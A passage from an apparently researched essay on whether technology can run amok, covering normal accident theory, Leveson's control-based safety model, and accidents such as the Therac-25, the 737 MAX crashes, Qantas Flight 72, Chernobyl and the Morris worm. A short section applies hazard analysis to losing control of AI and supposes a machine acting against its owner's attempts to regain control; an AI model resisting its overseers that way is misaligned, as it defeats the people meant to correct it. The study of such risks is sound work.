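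Frederick Wolf tried to answer the criticism with a study of oil refineries, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). As Sammarco describes the method, Wolf modelled a refinery as processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where pipes join and staff monitor the flow. Wolf then used these to calculate an index of the largest number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous substances.

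This is useful support because Wolf scored complexity from a refinery's layout, not from its accidents. But a refinery with more units and pipes also has more places to leak, so other theories would predict much the same result. Many releases probably also result from ordinary component failures, which Perrow's theory is not meant to explain.

Sammarco, a mine-safety researcher, tested whether complexity makes a system harder to understand. Thirty-two people operated two versions of a simulated lighting control system, one more complex than the other, and half of them started with each version. They rated the more complex version as less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of Sammarco's 15 mathematical measures of complexity also correlated with these ratings. A lighting system is very different from a reactor, but the result supports the part of Perrow's argument that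 says complex systems are harder for operators to understand.

### How tight the coupling has to be

The coupling at Three Mile Island was loose enough to give the operators time to act. They had more than two hours to close one valve, and a crew at Davis-Besse had done the same in 20 minutes. But the operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood what was happening.

Coupling also depends partly on money, since a firm that cuts spare staff and stock leaves less room for mistakes. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997 and found a link between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases. The link was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as strong in about one in a hundred such studies. Wolf suggested that coupling may result from managers'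 budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process.

Spending on safety equipment did not show the same effect. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which describes the same sample, found that capital spending on health, environment and safety was not significantly linked to either releases or injuries. Perhaps slack matters more than extra equipment, or perhaps refineries with bad records spend more because of those records, which would hide any benefit.

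### Whether an organisation can be both centralised and decentralised

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began to study organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought very difficult. They went aboard American aircraft carriers, where young and often inexperienced crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a strict hierarchy that partly flattens during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flights when something looks wrong, without asking a superior and without being punished for a mistaken call.

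The psychologist Karl Weick explained that such an arrangement can work because members share so much training that they respond to a crisis in a uniform way, even when each of them acts alone. The carriers needed a lot of practice to achieve this, because almost the whole crew changed every 40 months or so. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks rise.

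*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that these cases do not refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers can delay or divert planes, at least in peacetime, when the researchers observed them. A junior sailor can also decide only to stop, which is usually the safe choice on a flight deck. At Three Mile Island, the operators had to choose between adding water and holding it back. Both looked dangerous, and a general permission to stop would not have told them which to choose.

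The critics also say that high-reliability organisations understand their technology almost completely, and so are not complex in Perrow's sense. This conclusion seems hasty, because Rochlin and colleagues report that nobody on or off the ship can know the content and order of every task. A crew may understand every catapult and aircraft and still be surprised by how the day's work fits together. But the sample has another weakness. The high-reliability researchers acknowledge in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units they studied, such as flight operations, were not necessarily representative of the larger organisation.

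Perrow's third premise is therefore too strong as a general rule. People can combine central discipline with local judgement where they can practise often and stop safely. It is much less clear that they can do so in a reactor emergency that nobody has rehearsed.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. That history was a good test of the high-reliability view because the armed forces had money, discipline and constant training, and avoiding an accident was clearly important.

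Sagan still found many near misses. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, and pilots went to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them before they took off by driving a car onto the runway and flashing its headlights.

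Sagan argued that backups and safety devices can do harm, because they add interactions and encourage people to take more risks. In January 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force had bombers circling there as part of its warning system, to report whether an attack had destroyed the station. If the bomber had hit the station, Air Force commanders could have mistaken the accident for an attack.

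Sagan also identified self-interest as a cause, which Perrow had not emphasised. Officers and units sometimes hid mistakes or drew convenient lessons from them to protect their reputations or other interests. As a result, according to Perrow's summary, training was ineffective and people often did not learn from accidents. Self-interest explains the silence after Davis-Besse better than an unforeseeable interaction does.

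Near misses are hard to interpret, however. Sagan's cases show that failures do combine in surprising ways, and they refute the view that good organisation removes the danger. But none of them led to a war, and at Volk Field there was enough slack for one person with a car to correct the error, so we cannot tell from them how close they came to war.

### What happened to accident rates

Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that the growth of air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis" and that accidents in nuclear and chemical plants seemed bound to increase.

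The forecast about aviation was wrong. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell nearly fortyfold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. In 2023 no airline had a fatal accident with a passenger jet, according to the International Air Transport Association.

Perrow deserves some credit for the explanation, though. According to the same entry, jet engines are simpler than the piston engines they replaced, and separation rules loosened the coupling between aircraft. Aviation became safer partly by moving away from the dangerous corner of the chart, but it can also move back. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, in a place where a helicopter route passed close beneath a runway approach.

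Nuclear power is harder to judge because meltdowns are rare. The President's Commission noted that American plants had operated for more than 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) by 1979. It concluded from an earlier study of reactor risks that an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected during that period". The United States has since added more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. If the true rate had stayed at one meltdown per 400 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without one would be about one in 22,000.

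But the rate of one in 400 was an estimate and may have been too high. American reactors have had one meltdown in roughly 4,400 reactor-years. Even if the risk never changed, there would be about a one in eleven chance of that meltdown falling within the first 400. The record therefore suggests that reactors became safer but does not prove it. The NRC credits the reforms it made after 1979, including better training, controls and instruments, and inspectors based near every plant. The American record also leaves out accidents elsewhere, such as the one at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011 after a tsunami cut off their power.

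### What "inevitable" can mean

One meaning of "inevitable" is that an accident will happen eventually. If a plant has a constant one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one over 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. The same is true of a dam, or anything else with a constant risk above zero, so serious accidents are inevitable in this sense whether or not a system is complex.

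An accident can be possible every year and still probably never happen, if the risk keeps falling. Suppose the risk is one in 100 in the first year and engineers cut it by a tenth every year. The yearly risks will never add up to more than 0.1, and the chance that the accident ever happens is a little under 10 per cent.

Perrow's theory is more interesting if it means that complexity and tight coupling create a minimum risk that no amount of care can reduce. Falling accident rates could count against this claim only if a system stays complex and tightly coupled as it gets safer. Aircraft may be an example, since Perrow classed them as complex and tightly coupled, and they now carry far more software than in 1984. A defender could answer that other changes have made aircraft simpler overall, and nobody can settle this without an agreed measure of complexity.

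*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out a related difficulty, which is that however long a system runs without a system accident, one could still happen later. This is a good reason to stay careful after a decade without one, but it gives us little reason to believe that there is a minimum accident rate that no safety measure can reduce.

### Leveson's alternative

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who investigated the accidents with the Therac-25 radiation machine, accepts that complexity and coupling are dangerous but rejects Perrow's conclusion. Dulac and colleagues, including Leveson, object that the only engineering remedy Perrow considers is redundancy, or adding backups. They agree that backups can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part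 of the core.

But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to interact, or fit interlocks that prevent unsafe actions. Many of these measures make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every combination of failures. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways a ship might sink.

In Leveson's own theory, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a problem of control. Engineers first decide which limits the system must stay within, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. Then they work out who or what enforces each limit, from the machine itself up to managers and regulators. Every controller, whether a person or a program, needs a model of what it controls and feedback to keep that model correct. An accident happens when this arrangement fails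 to enforce a limit, which can happen even if no part has broken.

The Mars Polar Lander is an example. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal. The software treated this signal as a sign of landing, because its engineers had been told that was what it meant, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both did what their designers had specified. The requirement itself was flawed, so a second copy of the software would have made the same mistake.

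The theory also explains Three Mile Island well. The operators had a wrong model of the plant because their feedback was misleading and incomplete. A light showed the signal sent to the valve, but no light showed the valve's position, and no gauge measured the water level around the core. Engineers could have fixed both gaps without predicting the whole sequence of events.

Control can also weaken gradually. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had earlier closed a government laboratory that tested water, and nobody required the private laboratories that replaced it to report contamination to the government. The officials responsible for the water therefore no longer received the information they needed to use the powers they still had.

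This is a better guide to prevention than Perrow's theory, but it does not show that people will follow the guide. Dulac and colleagues report that the space shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among its roughly 4,000 most critical components. Foam had been breaking off its fuel tank for two decades, and every attempt to fix this had failed. They add that safety measures tend to weaken when managers are under pressure to save money. A more forgiving design also usually has drawbacks. Perrow's example is Canada's reactors, which are reportedly safer than American ones but much less efficient.

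The remaining disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Perrow thinks we cannot have some systems without accidents, while Leveson thinks we could if we accepted slower or more expensive versions. Leveson has the stronger case about what engineers can do, because so many accidents had known and affordable remedies. But a government deciding whether to permit a dangerous technology also has to ask what the operators will do after 20 years of tight budgets, and Perrow's pessimism is more reasonable on that question.

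### Applying the method to AI

Researchers have begun to use Leveson's approach to study how people could lose control of AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies STPA, the approach's method of hazard analysis, which starts from the losses people want to prevent. Analysts map who controls what, identify which commands would be unsafe, and look for reasons somebody might give them. The paper adds prompts about AI for each part of the control loop, including the controller's model, the sensors and delays. Its worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

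The method suits AI in one important way, because it does not assume that something must break for an accident to happen. An AI system could operate exactly as its developers trained it and still cause harm if the people around it lack the right information or powers. But the paper covers only a simple arrangement with one controller, and leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that modify their own training. It also does not address alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers want. A stuck valve does not look for another way to stay open, but the guard robot locks a second door when its owner tries to come in. Controlling that robot would require a system that still works when the machine acts against it.

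## Accidents in which a machine overrode or misled its operators

At Three Mile Island, the operators themselves turned down the pumps that were protecting the core. In the accidents with the Therac-25 radiation machine, the Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas Flight 72, a computer gave the harmful command, and the people present either did not know about it or could not overcome it in time. The records are detailed enough to distinguish malfunctions, in which a part or program fails to do what its makers specified, from flawed requirements, in which the system meets a specification that is itself unsafe.

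### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer. The machine could aim electrons at tumours near the skin, or fire them at a target to make X-rays that reached deeper tumours. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam's path for X-ray treatment, or magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. The main danger was that the machine would fire the stronger beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

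An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this independently of the computer. Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. AECL's safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. Eleven Therac-25s went into use, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave massive overdoses to six patients that we know of.

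On 21 March 1986 a man in Tyler, Texas, came for an electron treatment of 180 rads, a normal dose. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". The screen showed that the beam was ready. When the operator turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the manual did not explain. It also displayed a "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. The display showed that the machine had delivered 6 of 202 units of radiation, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed.

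Pressing the key to resume treatment was normal practice. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, up to 40 times a day at one clinic, and the operator's instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that an overdose seemed virtually impossible. But the patient had felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key, and the next shock seemed to go through his arm. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator, outside the shielded room, learned that something was wrong only when he pounded on the door. Simulations later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months after the accident.

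AECL's engineers could not reproduce the error and reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator corrected the same typing mistake and the machine burned another man's face. The man died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat what had happened. They eventually found that the overdose depended on how fast the operator edited the prescription.

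Leveson and Turner trace the error to two parts of the program that ran at the same time. Once the operator had filled in the form, one part began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. It was meant to keep checking whether the operator had changed the prescription, but it cleared a marker too early and stopped checking after the first magnet. If the operator made a change and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds, this part did not detect it and kept the X-ray settings. The other part registered the change and moved the turntable to the electron position, and the program did not compare the turntable's position with the settings the first part had kept.

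The overdose also pushed the chambers that measured radiation past their limit, which is why the display showed such a small dose. The software was only displaying the chambers' reading, although Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that it "lied" to the operators.

AECL was still working on permanent repairs when a different programming error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the turntable unless a counter stood at zero. Every pass through a set-up routine added one to the counter, which could not go above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments, so the program skipped the check. A patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and died in April from complications related to the overdose.

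### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up further. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

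The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes how MCAS worked. It moved the plane's nose down only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was too high. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the nose down again. The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* explains that MCAS relied on a single sensor for this reading.

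In October 2018, engineers in Bali replaced a sensor on a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. An earlier repair had left the replacement 21 degrees out of alignment, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall and the nose kept dropping. An off-duty pilot in the spare seat pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain solved the problem by using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. The problem returned when the captain reconnected the motor, so the crew disconnected it again and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

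According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed but did not mention the nose-down movements or the cutout switches. An engineer flushed the tubes that carry air pressure to the instruments and released the aircraft for service.

The next morning, 29 October, another crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air Flight 610. They got the same warnings, and MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. Neither pilot knew about MCAS, because the manuals and training did not mention it. The captain kept bringing the nose back up while the first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not cover this problem. A controller, who did not know it was an emergency, interrupted them with eight changes of heading. The captain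 then handed over control without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little each time, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots to turn off the cutout switches if this happened and leave them off. On 10 March 2019 a faulty angle reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling hard on their controls. The data show the electric motor working again about half a minute before impact, which suggests that somebody had reconnected it. Five seconds after the pilots' last brief correction, MCAS moved the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

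Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted by mistake and rated the danger "major", the second lowest of four levels. It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, correct it at once without unusual skill or strength, and follow a procedure they knew from memory. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but it did not simulate the bad sensor reading that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time.

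All three real crews faced several alerts at once, and each responded differently. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how such a combination would affect pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and these crews' "real-world experiences".

### Qantas Flight 72

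Airbus designed the A330 to cope with a faulty instrument. Three units measured the angle of attack, and the flight computers compared their readings and normally used the average of two. If either of those two suddenly differed from the other readings, the computers instead used a value stored earlier for 1.2 seconds, usually long enough for a brief error to pass.

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet (about 11,300 metres) when one unit began to send bursts of false data. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received many warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, false angle readings arrived 1.2 seconds apart. The computers could not handle this pattern and commanded the aircraft to pitch down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), found that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw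 almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts undone.

The pilots brought the aircraft back to 37,000 feet and began working through the fault messages. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the computers commanded a milder one. The pilots thought the aircraft could dive again, so they declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, about 50 minutes after the first dive. The investigators judged their response timely and appropriate. Their response got the injured to medical help, but no response could have prevented the first dive.

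The investigators found that many of the false readings occurred because the unit's processor attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, but they could not determine exactly how this happened. They considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, heat, vibration, and interference from sources including a naval radio station near Learmonth, and judged each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck one of the chips, but there was too little evidence to tell.

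The fault had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit. The investigators therefore thought that a rare event had probably affected hardware that was slightly more vulnerable than usual. Without knowing the trigger, Airbus changed how the flight computers processed the readings so that the same pattern would no longer cause a dive.

### Malfunctions and flawed requirements

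The Therac-25's timing error was a malfunction. Although AECL had very little written specification for the software, the program included a check for late changes to the prescription, and that check did not work. Leveson and Turner write that this was unusual, since most computer-related accidents had come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions.

MCAS is an example of the more common kind. It responded to a false sensor reading as Boeing had specified, bringing the nose down when the reading was high and again five seconds later if the reading had not changed. A program can therefore follow its specification exactly and still kill people. The flight computers on the Qantas aircraft also followed their specification. In both cases, a malfunction in one part exposed a flawed requirement in another.

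The 737 MAX also had a software error that kept a warning message from appearing on some aircraft. Boeing's certified design called for every aircraft to show an alert when its two angle sensors disagreed, but a subcontractor's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing later found the error, decided that it did not affect safety, and left it for the next software update. KNKT concluded that the crew of the flight to Jakarta would most likely have reported the alert if it had appeared, and that the repair procedure for it would have found the faulty sensor.

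Engineers can find malfunctions by testing a program against its specification, but these tests won't reveal a flawed requirement, so engineers also have to question the specification. A good record doesn't prove that a system is safe either. Leveson notes that the Therac-25 software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this reliability as evidence of safety.

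The same programming error can be harmless on one machine and deadly on another. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that a Therac-20 blew fuses whenever new students used it. The students' odd edits to prescriptions were triggering the Tyler error, but the machine's separate circuits kept the beam off. Leveson warns in *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those too.

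The distinction between a malfunction and a design error depends on which specification we use. MCAS met Boeing's detailed specification but arguably not the broader US rule that pilots must be able to counter a failure in such a system without exceptional skill or strength. If the specification were simply "fly people safely", every fatal design error would be a malfunction. It is more useful to compare a program with the detailed instructions its engineers were given, because this shows whether the program or the instructions need correcting.

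### Whether the machines ran amok

All three cases meet the four conditions for running amok. The two kinds of aircraft accident injured or killed many people, and at least three Therac-25 patients died from overdoses or related complications. Nobody responsible intended the harm, and it came from the machines' own operation. The operator in Tyler pressed the keys to request an ordinary dose, but the machine delivered an overdose.

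People failed to stop the harm for different reasons. The operator in Tyler could have stopped the treatment but had no sign that the patient was in danger. The pilots of Lion Air 610 could feel the nose dropping and had switches that would have stopped it, but they did not realize they should use them. The Qantas pilots had no time to do anything about the first dive.

The Ethiopian crash is a harder case because by then Boeing and the FAA knew what MCAS could do, and they let the aircraft keep flying. An FAA analysis from December 2018, which a congressional committee made public a year later, estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime if the problem went unfixed. Boeing and the FAA therefore somewhat resemble the factory owner who knows about the smoke and keeps the furnace lit. But they expected the new instructions to protect passengers until Boeing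 had changed the software, and the pilots on board were trying to stop the dive. The crash still meets the fourth condition, though the regulator had accepted a risk that it could have removed by grounding the aircraft.

None of these machines ran amok in the strong sense. MCAS comes closest, because it kept undoing the pilots' corrections. But it did so by repeating one command after a fixed delay, and when the earlier crew disconnected the motor, it did not lower the nose another way. It was meant to keep the aircraft from stalling, which the pilots also wanted.

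### The sceptic's reading

A sceptic would say that these accidents show bad engineering and management, and that talk of technology running amok adds nothing. The investigations give this view a lot of support. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) quotes Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, as saying the Indonesian report confirmed "Boeing's failure to ensure a safe design" and a lack of adequate FAA oversight. Endsley, a specialist in how people work with machines, told Congress about shortcomings in how Boeing had designed the cockpit for its pilots.

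The case against AECL is even stronger. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch system and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant for the clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators asked AECL to install one. AECL did not announce that it would do so until February 1987, after the overdoses in Tyler and Yakima. Leveson and Turner also report that AECL told hospitals it knew of no similar accidents, even though it had been told of at least one.

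The Qantas accident fits this reading less well. Airbus's peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations had not revealed the problem. The aircraft type and its sister model had flown more than 28 million hours with only this one known case, which was within the rate that the certification rules allowed for an accident of this severity. The ATSB did find that Airbus had not fully considered what frequent bursts of false data might do. But to call that omission negligent, the sceptic would have to explain what a reasonably careful manufacturer would have done differently.

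Boeing's mistakes also do not fully explain why one Lion Air crew survived and another did not. Those mistakes were the same on both flights, which took place less than a day apart in the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. The earlier crew had a third pilot to help and had talked to an engineer about the recent repairs, and their captain disconnected the motor. To explain why the second crew died, we also have to look at what the aircraft did, what its instruments showed, and how much the pilots could work out in the time they had. The sceptic is right that better decisions at Boeing would have prevented the crash, but the pilots were also unable to control their aircraft.

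## Processes that grow faster than people can stop them

The third claim about technology running amok is that some processes grow faster than anyone can respond. These processes speed up as they go on, so every moment of delay makes them harder to stop. The computer command that pitched Qantas Flight 72 into its first dive also left the pilots no time to prevent the injuries, but it ended in less than two seconds.

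### Positive feedback

Feedback occurs when the result of a process affects the process itself. In negative feedback, the result slows the process down, as when a warm room makes a thermostat switch off the heater. In positive feedback, the result speeds the process up. If a singer holds a microphone too close to a loudspeaker, the microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks it up again. The sound soon grows into a howl.

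When something grows at a rate proportional to its present size, its growth is exponential:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(t/T)

N₀ is the starting amount, t is the elapsed time, and e is about 2.718. T is the time the amount takes to multiply by e, which engineers call one e-fold. After ten e-folds, the amount is about 22,000 times the starting amount.

Positive feedback isn't dangerous in itself. Savings that earn 3 per cent interest a year also grow exponentially, but one e-fold takes about 34 years, so the owner has plenty of time to close the account. A runaway process multiplies harm faster than people can detect it, decide what to do and act. Suppose these steps take a total time D, the process is at level N₀ when somebody could first notice it, and it does serious harm at level N*. People will be too late if

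D > T × ln(N*/N₀)

If serious harm begins at 1,000 times the level that people can first notice, they have about 6.9 e-folds (each a growth by a factor of about 2.7) to stop it. That is almost a week if an e-fold takes a day, but only 0.7 seconds if it takes a tenth of a second. A detector ten times as sensitive would add just 2.3 e-folds, or less than a quarter of a second in the fast case. Slowing the process helps more, because doubling the time per e-fold doubles the time available.

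### Why people can control a nuclear reactor

In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Power stays steady if each generation of neutrons is as large as the last. If each generation is 0.1 per cent larger, power grows exponentially, and it grows faster when generations are shorter.

More than 99 per cent of the neutrons are "prompt", meaning they come out at the moment a nucleus splits. *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a lecture from Brigham Young University, uses a prompt neutron lifetime of a ten-thousandth of a second in a worked example. If all neutrons were prompt, T would be 0.0001 ÷ 0.001, or a tenth of a second, and power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second. The lecture also gives a lifetime about twice as long for uranium-235, which would reduce the rise to 117-fold, still far too fast for an operator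 to stop.

About 0.65 per cent of the neutrons come from the decaying fragments of split nuclei, after an average delay of 12.8 seconds. They raise the average delay for all neutrons to about 0.083 seconds (0.0065 × 12.8). T becomes 83 seconds, so power rises by only 1.2 per cent in a second. Using a single average delay is a simplification. Kadak (2008), in *Reactor Kinetics and Control*, divides delayed neutrons into six groups with half-lives from a quarter of a second to a minute, and treating each group separately gives a T of a little under a minute.

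If an operator takes ten seconds to notice a rise in power and lower a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, power will have risen by 13 to 20 per cent with delayed neutrons. With prompt neutrons alone, the formula says power would multiply by a 44-digit number. In practice, the reactor would have destroyed itself long before the operator acted.

This protection ends if the growth per generation reaches the delayed neutrons' share, about 0.65 per cent, because prompt neutrons alone can then sustain the chain reaction. Engineers call this state "prompt critical", and beyond it power can rise at the much faster rate set by the prompt neutrons.

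### The power surge at Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a type that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbed fewer, so when the water boiled, more nuclei split, producing more heat and more steam. Normally other effects of rising power outweighed this feedback. But according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the International Atomic Energy Agency's revised account, losing all the water from an RBMK that had been running for some time would add reactivity equal to four to five times the delayed neutrons' share. Boiling could therefore take the reactor well past prompt critical.

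In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the operators were preparing to test whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had planned to run the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but its power fell to 30 and they could raise it only to 200. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, so they withdrew almost all the control rods to compensate. They did not know that this made the steam feedback stronger. When they started the test, four of the eight pumps slowed with the turbine, and more of the water boiled.

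At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods needed 18 seconds to travel all the way into the core, but according to Nuclear Engineering International, alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds after the button was pressed. The operators recorded "severe shocks" and noted that the rods had stopped before reaching the bottom. Power is thought to have peaked at about 100 times its normal maximum, and the explosion threw aside the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover. Two workers died within hours, and 28 other people died of radiation sickness in the following months.

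The emergency shutdown probably made the surge worse. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. As a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the chain reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The IAEA's advisers thought this was probably decisive, though they accepted that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The slowing pumps might have been enough to start it, and a burst fuel channel could have caused much the same accident.

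Whatever the trigger was, the shutdown took 18 seconds, which was too slow to stop a surge that took a few seconds. The advisers criticised the design for relying on quick action by the staff, when automatic systems should have acted as soon as the reactor became unsafe. The staff were also short of information, because the computer that calculated how much control the rods still provided was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

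Engineers had discovered the problem with the rods at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised to correct it, but did not. As with the 737 MAX, the people responsible had tolerated a known danger without expecting the disaster, and the operators were trying to shut the reactor down when it exploded, so it ran amok in the weak sense. After the accident, engineers weakened the steam feedback, made the shutdown faster and added a control-room display of the rods' remaining control. These changes increased T and reduced D in the formula.

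### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to expose weak security on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against a criminal conviction, describes how he tried to limit the copying. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, because several copies would slow the machine down and attract attention. But Morris worried that administrators would make their computers answer "yes" falsely, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer.

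Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer for an existing copy. If the worm had always stopped when it found one, there could never have been more copies than vulnerable computers. But one time in seven it copied itself anyway, which removed this limit. Once every vulnerable computer had a copy, the number of copies could still grow exponentially, at roughly a seventh of the original rate, until the computers were overloaded.

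The rule was a flawed requirement, and the worm also malfunctioned. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took the program apart and found that its check for existing copies often failed if several copies started at about the same time or if the computer was busy (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989, *With Microscope and Tweezers*). Extra copies made computers busier, which made the check more likely to fail. A computer with several copies also spread the worm faster.

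Morris released the worm on 2 November and soon saw that it was out of control. He and a friend at Harvard arranged for an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, which went out at 3:34 the next morning. A computer that should have relayed the message was down, so the message was held up for about 20 hours. Meanwhile, machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. The court put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 for each site. The well-known figure of 6,000 infected computers is much less reliable. MIT staff had guessed that the worm infected a tenth of their 2,000 machines, and reporters applied the same fraction to the whole internet.

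Programmers at Berkeley published the first instructions for halting the worm at about 5 a.m., less than 12 hours after its discovery, according to *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988). They suggested, among other things, renaming the program that each computer used to compile code. This stopped the worm because it had to compile part of itself on arrival. Many sites had already shut off their electronic mail, so the instructions did not reach them, though the worm could still get in by other routes.

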